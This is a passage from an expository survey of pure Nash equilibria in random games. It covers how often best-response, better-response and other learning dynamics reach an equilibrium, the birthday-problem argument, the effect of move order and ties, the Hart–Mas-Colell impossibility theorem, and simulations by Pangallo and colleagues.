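These results do not overturn the collapse on networks with few neighbours, because the two limits come in a different order. In an earlier paper, *A Study on the Stability and Efficiency of Graphical Games*, Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues (2013) simulated square grids with four strategies per player and found that the share of games with an equilibrium seemed to level off near 63%. That share must eventually fall toward zero as the grid grows, because any two neighbours have a small but fixed chance of ignoring everyone else and having no equilibrium between them,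 and a large enough grid will almost certainly contain such a pair. But the chance for a given pair is only about 10⁻³⁰⁴, so such pairs do not matter on grids of any realistic size.

Such pairs are also too rare to explain why simulated games often lack an equilibrium. With three strategies per player, only about 20% of grids with 250 players had an equilibrium, although almost none of those grids can have contained a pair that ignores everyone else. The conflicts that prevent an equilibrium there must involve larger groups of players.

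Even when a game has no pure equilibrium, it may be possible to leave only a few players wanting to switch. Ismaili and colleagues (2013) also computed the smallest share of players who must be left in this position. On paths and binary trees this share settles between 3% and 6%, and on grids it is below 2%. If players are instead split into separate pairs, the share is similar, at one in sixteen, because one pair in eight plays matching pennies and one player in each such pair always wants to switch. On a path of 200 players, where a pure equilibrium almost never exists, fixing the strategies of about ten players is typically enough to ensure that no one else wants to switch.

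## Whether best-response play finds an equilibrium

A game can have a pure equilibrium that its players never find. Among random two-player games with 100 strategies per player, 64% have a pure equilibrium, but players who start at a random profile and take turns best-responding reach one in only 17% of all such games. With three or more players, the success rate in large games can be close to zero or close to 63%, depending on the order in which the players move.

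### Two players and the birthday problem

Suppose Column moves first. Column's best response to Row's starting strategy is equally likely to be any of Column's k strategies, Row's best response to that is equally likely to be any of Row's, and so on. Each move is a new random draw until a player draws a strategy to which the opponent has already responded. From then on, play repeats itself. If the player is already using that strategy, neither player has a reason to move, and play has reached an equilibrium. If the player used it earlier and has since switched away, play has entered a cycle.

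After t draws, each player has about t/2 earlier strategies that would cause a repeat. The probability of making t draws without one is therefore a product of t factors,

1 × (1 − 1/k)(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)(1 − 2/k)… ≈ e^(−t²/(4k)).

Adding these probabilities over all t gives an average of about √(πk) draws before play repeats itself, or nearly 18 with 100 strategies each. The number is small for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday: the number of pairs that could match grows much faster than the number of draws. Exactly one of the k strategies is the one the player is already using, so each draw produces an equilibrium with probability 1/k. The probability that play ends at an equilibrium is therefore about

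√(πk) × 1/k = √(π/k).

Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When “Better” is better than “Best”*, use this kind of argument to prove that the probability is at most 1/k + √(π/k). Heinrich and colleagues give the exact value, which for equal numbers of strategies is

(1/k) × [1 + (1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)²(1 − 2/k) + …].

| Strategies per player | Games with a pure equilibrium | Play reaches one, exact | √(π/k) |
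|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.2% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

The approximation is slightly too high, but the error shrinks quickly. The simulations by Heinrich and colleagues match the exact formula up to sampling noise. Choosing the next player by a coin toss does not change these figures. A player who gets two turns in a row does nothing on the second, so play visits the same profiles and takes about twice as long.

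The loops of the strategy graph give the same answer. If M of each player's strategies are on loops, a path from a random start is equally likely to join the loops at any of them. On average, exactly one of the M belongs to an equilibrium, whatever M is, so the probability that play reaches an equilibrium is the average of 1/M. This is comparable to 1/√k, because M is typically comparable to √k. Most play ends up in long cycles, although these cycles do not make equilibria any rarer in two-player games.

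### Why any improvement works better than the best one

In another version of the process, the player who moves picks at random from all the strategies that would raise their payoff, instead of always taking the best. Amiet and colleagues prove that under this rule the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is 1 − 1/e, with an error of order 1/k. That is also the limiting probability that a pure equilibrium exists, so in large games play almost always finds one if there is one.

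When each player has 100 strategies, the player who wants to move at a profile on a best-response cycle typically has around 50 better strategies, and nearly all of them lead off the cycle.

To hold players who accept any improvement, a set of profiles must contain every improving move from each of its members. The smallest such trap has four profiles, in two rows and two columns. In both rows, Column's two payoffs within the trap must be the two highest in the row, and in both columns the same must hold for Row. Each of these four conditions has probability 1/C(k, 2). The four profiles must also form a cycle, which has probability 1/8. There are C(k, 2)² ways to choose the rows and columns, so the average number of four-profile traps is

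1/(8·C(k, 2)²).

With 100 strategies each, this is about one in 200 million games. The average number of best-response cycles with four profiles is 0.49.

Larger traps must satisfy more conditions of the same kind. If a trap contains v of the profiles in a given row, those profiles must give Column its v highest payoffs in that row, which happens with probability 1/C(k, v). Amiet and colleagues show that the probability that a game has both a pure equilibrium and a trap of any size tends to zero at a rate close to 1/k³. Their theorem does not bound the number of moves that play needs to reach an equilibrium.

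### Three or more players: who moves next

The order of moves makes no difference to whether best-response play finds an equilibrium in two-player games, but Heinrich and colleagues find that it makes an extreme difference with more players. They compare a fixed order, in which players 1 to n move in turn and then start again, with a random order, in which each mover is picked uniformly at random.

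Under a fixed order, the birthday argument applies again. Let q be the number of combinations of the other players' strategies that a player can face, which is kⁿ⁻¹ when everyone has k strategies. A player who faces the same combination for a second time makes the same choice as before. Because the order is fixed, everything that follows also repeats. This typically happens after a number of rounds comparable to √q, while each move has a chance of only about 1/q of reaching an equilibrium. For n > 2, Heinrich and colleagues prove that

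1/(4√(nq)) ≤ P(play reaches an equilibrium) ≤ 6n√(log q)/√q.

Both bounds tend to zero as players are added or as every player's number of strategies grows, although about 63% of large games have an equilibrium. The bounds are far apart for games of moderate size. With three players and 1,000 strategies each, the lower bound is 0.014% and the upper bound is 6.7%.

For each size of game, Heinrich and colleagues estimated the success rate more precisely by drawing ten batches of 1,000 games and running play once in each game. Games with the same q had similar success rates even when they had different numbers of players, and these rates were reasonably close to the exact two-player curve with q in place of k. By this approximation, three players with ten strategies each (q = 100) should succeed about 17% of the time, like two players with 100 strategies each. Ten players with two strategies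 each (q = 512) should succeed about 8% of the time.

Wiese and Heinrich set a stricter test. They count the games in which play in a fixed order reaches an equilibrium from every starting profile. With two players, these are the games without a best-response cycle, and the share that also have exactly r equilibria is

(2k − r)/(k²ʳ⁺²(r − 1)!) × [k!/(k − r)!]².

For r = 1, this is (2 − 1/k)/k. Most games that pass the test have a single equilibrium when each player has at most nine strategies, but fewer than half do when each has ten or more. As k grows, this share tends to 1/e. With three players and ten strategies each, only 2.7% of all games have a single equilibrium that players always reach when they move in a fixed order.

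Best-response play fails much less often in small games. Of the 4,096 best-response graphs for three players with two strategies each, 3,134 have a pure equilibrium, and 2,870 of these pass Wiese and Heinrich's test. In the other 264, play in a fixed order cycles forever from at least one start. Under a random order, play eventually reaches an equilibrium in all 3,134, because they are all weakly acyclic.

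The simulations with a random order show the same advantage in larger games. With three or more players, the success rate quickly settles near 63%, so play finds an equilibrium in almost every game that has one. When Heinrich and colleagues published these results, only the case of many players with two strategies each had been proved. They conjectured that with more than two players, the success rate among games with an equilibrium tends to 100% as q grows.

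The later connectivity theorems confirm this when the number of players grows, but not when it stays fixed. With three players and many strategies, about 0.5% of games with an equilibrium have only isolated equilibria, which play from a random start almost never reaches. Play therefore finds an equilibrium in about 99.5% of the games that have one, in the limit of many strategies. The simulations could hardly have detected these failures, which would lower the overall success rate by about 0.3 percentage points, while the sampling error with 10,000 games is about 0.5 points.

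Heinrich and colleagues also tried orders between the two extremes. They drew a random list of players in which everyone appears at least once, and repeated it indefinitely. The shortest such list, in which each player appears once, gives a fixed order. In three-player games with two or three strategies each, longer lists led to an equilibrium more often, but play took more moves on average when it succeeded.

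### Ties and random walks

Payoff ties create many more equilibria and can also create many more traps. As before, let a be the probability that two payoffs tie in a game with n players and two strategies each. The average number of equilibria is then (1 + a)ⁿ.

The smallest traps have four profiles, which two players cycle through while none of the other n − 2 players wants to move at any of them. Each of these players is content at a given profile with probability (1 + a)/2, so all of them are content at all four profiles with probability ((1 + a)/2)^(4(n − 2)). The number of ways to choose the four profiles grows roughly like 2ⁿ. Apart from factors that change more slowly, the average number of four-profile traps therefore behaves like

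((1 + a)⁴/8)ⁿ.

The expected number of traps grows with n once a exceeds 2^(3/4) − 1, or about 0.68. Below that value, large games almost never have a trap, and an earlier proof showed that best-response play in a random order reaches an equilibrium. In *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games*, Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024) extend this result to every a strictly between 0 and 1, showing that with high probability play reaches an equilibrium before it enters any trap.

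Play reaches an equilibrium before a trap because equilibria outnumber traps. The ratio of the traps' growth rate to that of equilibria is (1 + a)³/8, which is below 1 when a < 1. With 15 players and a tie probability of 0.9, a game has about 15,000 equilibria on average, but only about 0.75 four-profile traps. Play could still start near the traps, so Collevecchio and colleagues study their locations as well as their numbers. They group nearby traps and equilibria into clusters and show that play can visit many of these clusters, most of which contain only equilibria. On each visit, play has a reasonable chance of ending at an equilibrium there.

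The theorem applies to best-response play and to any other process that stops at equilibria and follows each improving move with a probability that does not shrink too fast as players are added. One such process is a simple random walk, in which a random player switches at every step, whether or not the switch benefits that player. In large games with ties, even this walk reaches an equilibrium before it meets a trap. In simulations with 15 players, best-response play typically reached an equilibrium in fewer steps than the random walk, and the median number of steps fell as ties became more common. Play therefore succeeds in these games in large part because equilibria are abundant, and nearly all of them depend on some player being indifferent.

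### The impossibility theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell

Best-response play can fail even when players move in a random order, and Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no simple rule always works. A rule is simple if it stays the same over time and each player's next move depends only on their own preferences and the profile just played. The move may involve chance.

Johnston and colleagues' version of the theorem also draws on a 2014 paper by Jaggard, Lutz, Schapira and Wright. No simple rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium in every generic game that has one. This holds for four or more players with any numbers of strategies, and for three players with at least three strategies each. The theorem does not cover three players with two strategies each, where best responses in a random order always reach a pure equilibrium if the generic game has one.

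The proof uses a game with a pure equilibrium and, elsewhere, a cycle in which each profile has exactly one outgoing arrow. At any profile v on the cycle, only one player, j, wants to move. If we change j's preferences so that v becomes the only equilibrium, a rule that always succeeds must keep everyone at v. But the other players know only their own preferences and the last profile, and neither has changed, so they must also stay at v in the original game, and only j can move from there. The same reasoning applies at every profile on the cycle, so play goes round it forever and never reaches the equilibrium.

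The argument shows that success is not guaranteed in every game, and one game of each size where play fails is enough to show this. Results about typical games depend on how common such games are. Cycles like the one in the proof are very rare when there are many players, because at each profile in the cycle all players but one must already be playing a best response.

A simple rule can therefore succeed almost everywhere. In one such rule, each player independently switches to a best response with a fixed probability in every period and otherwise repeats their last strategy. The chance of repeating matters because players may move at the same time. In the coordination game with strategies a, b, α and β, if players at (a, β) both switch, they land on (b, α), and if both switch again, they return to (a, β). If only one switches, they coordinate.

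Peyton Young proved in 2004 that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. Together with the connectivity theorems, this means that among games with a pure equilibrium, the share in which the rule fails goes to zero as the number of players grows. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem still holds, but it concerns a very small share of these games.

The impossibility also depends on players remembering only the last profile. Johnston and colleagues note that some rules based on the last two profiles reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. None of these guarantees implies that play reaches equilibrium quickly. Johnston and colleagues expect the time needed by best responses with random repetition to grow exponentially.

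### Do cycles also predict how people learn?

Real players seldom respond only to their opponent's last move. Pangallo and colleagues therefore tested whether best-response cycles predict the behaviour of six other learning rules in two-player games. They chose rules that experiments with people support or that biologists use to model evolution.

| Rule | How a player adjusts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Favours strategies that have paid more than the player has come to expect |
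| Fictitious play | Best-responds to the frequencies of all the opponent's past moves |
| Replicator dynamics | Shifts probability towards strategies that do better than average, in proportion to how often the player already uses them |
| Experience-weighted attraction | Scores each strategy by what it earned or would have earned, and favours high scores |
| The same with noise | Updates the scores after each single move by the opponent, instead of after seeing many |
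| Level-k learning | Predicts the opponent's next mix, assuming they use experience-weighted attraction, and prepares for it |

In the main test, each player had 20 strategies and all 800 payoffs were independent draws from a normal distribution. Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 games and ran each rule from 100 random starting points per game. They counted a run as convergent if the players' strategies settled at a pure or a mixed equilibrium.

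Their predictor is the share of loop strategies that belong to cycles instead of equilibria. If M of each player's strategies are on loops and N of these belong to pure equilibria, the share is

F = (M − N)/M.

In the four-by-four game discussed at the beginning, M is 3 and N is 1, so F is 2/3. Five of the eight strategies lead into the cycle and three to the equilibrium, but the share leading into the cycle averages exactly 2/3 over all four-by-four games with one equilibrium and one cycle of order 2. F therefore measures how often best-response play fails to reach an equilibrium, and its average over all games is 1 minus the success probability in the birthday argument. Pangallo and colleagues report an average F of 0.70 for games with 30 strategies per player, which agrees with the 29.7% success rate from the exact formula.

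They then grouped games with the same numbers of equilibria and cycles of each order, and compared F with the average rate at which each rule failed to converge. With groups weighted by size, the share of the variation that F accounted for (R²) was 0.78 for fictitious play and between 0.83 and 0.87 for the other five rules. The fit is striking because these rules use longer memories than best-response play, and most have parameters of their own.

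However, the figures are averages over groups of games, which hide the differences between games in a group, so F would predict the outcome of a single game less well. Part of the fit also comes from games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 35% of games with 20 strategies per player. F is 1 in all of these games, and a rule that rarely settles at mixed equilibria will nearly always fail in them, regardless of how long or numerous their cycles are.

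F does not account for every failure to find an equilibrium. In games with one pure equilibrium and no best-response cycle, the rules still typically failed in about 35% of runs, and replicator dynamics in about 60%, partly because of numerical limits. Some of these failures involve cycles of moves that are improvements but not best responses. In one three-by-three example, the probability of Row's best response under replicator dynamics is so low, around 10⁻⁵³, that another improving strategy takes over before the best response can recover. The two-player theorem about better responses does not rule this out, because it assumes that players pick at random from all improvements.

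The prediction can also err in the other direction, because some rules sometimes converge in games where best responses must cycle. Fictitious play settled at a mixed equilibrium in 32% of runs and reinforcement learning in 21%. To isolate the effect of payoff size, Pangallo and colleagues set the payoff of every best response to 1 and all other payoffs to 0. This keeps the cycles and pure equilibria but removes improvements that are not best responses. R² then rose to at least 0.98 for every rule except fictitious play, for which it was 0.62.

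Pangallo and colleagues also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At a correlation of −0.7, about 70% of runs failed to converge when each player had four strategies, and nearly all failed when each had eight. With positively correlated payoffs, convergence was almost certain at every size they tried. F tracked these changes well for every rule except fictitious play, which often converged in large competitive games.

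F rises when equilibria disappear, as they do in large zero-sum games, so a higher F in competitive games does not necessarily mean more cycles. Where F is close to 1 for this reason, the lack of equilibria explains the failures at least as well as the cycles do.

### From random games to real ones

Simulations like these are useful for showing how changing one assumption affects the outcome when the rest stay fixed. They are much weaker evidence about how often real players reach equilibrium, because that also depends on which games people play and how they move.

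Wiese and Heinrich find that when players move in a fixed order, games in which best-response play reaches an equilibrium from every starting point become rare as games grow. They argue that models built on such games could therefore mislead in complex settings such as climate change or financial markets. But when three or more players move in a random order, best-response play reaches an equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. The same random games therefore support opposite expectations about complex situations, depending on an assumption about the order of moves that is unrelated to payoffs.

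Pangallo and colleagues argue, more narrowly, that equilibrium is a risky assumption when players have many strategies and opposed interests, unless something about the situation favours convergence. Their results support this for two players using the kinds of learning rules they tested. In designed systems, such as online auctions or internet routing, engineers can choose both the game and the learning rule so that play converges.

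Pangallo and colleagues mixed random games with potential games, using a weight from 0 for a fully random game to 1 for an exact potential game. At a weight of 0.8, the average F was only 0.05 when each player had three strategies, but 0.35 when each had 50. A large game that is close to a potential game can therefore still have substantial cycles, and a modeller who relies on the theorem for exact potential games could be badly wrong about how players will behave in it.

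Johnston and colleagues cite work by Martin Bichler and coauthors, whose learning algorithm consistently computed equilibria in a wide range of auctions, although no theorem guarantees that it will. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the connectedness of typical games is some reason to expect this success. The special structure of auctions could explain it equally well. Running the same algorithm on random games of the same size would be one way to separate the two explanations.
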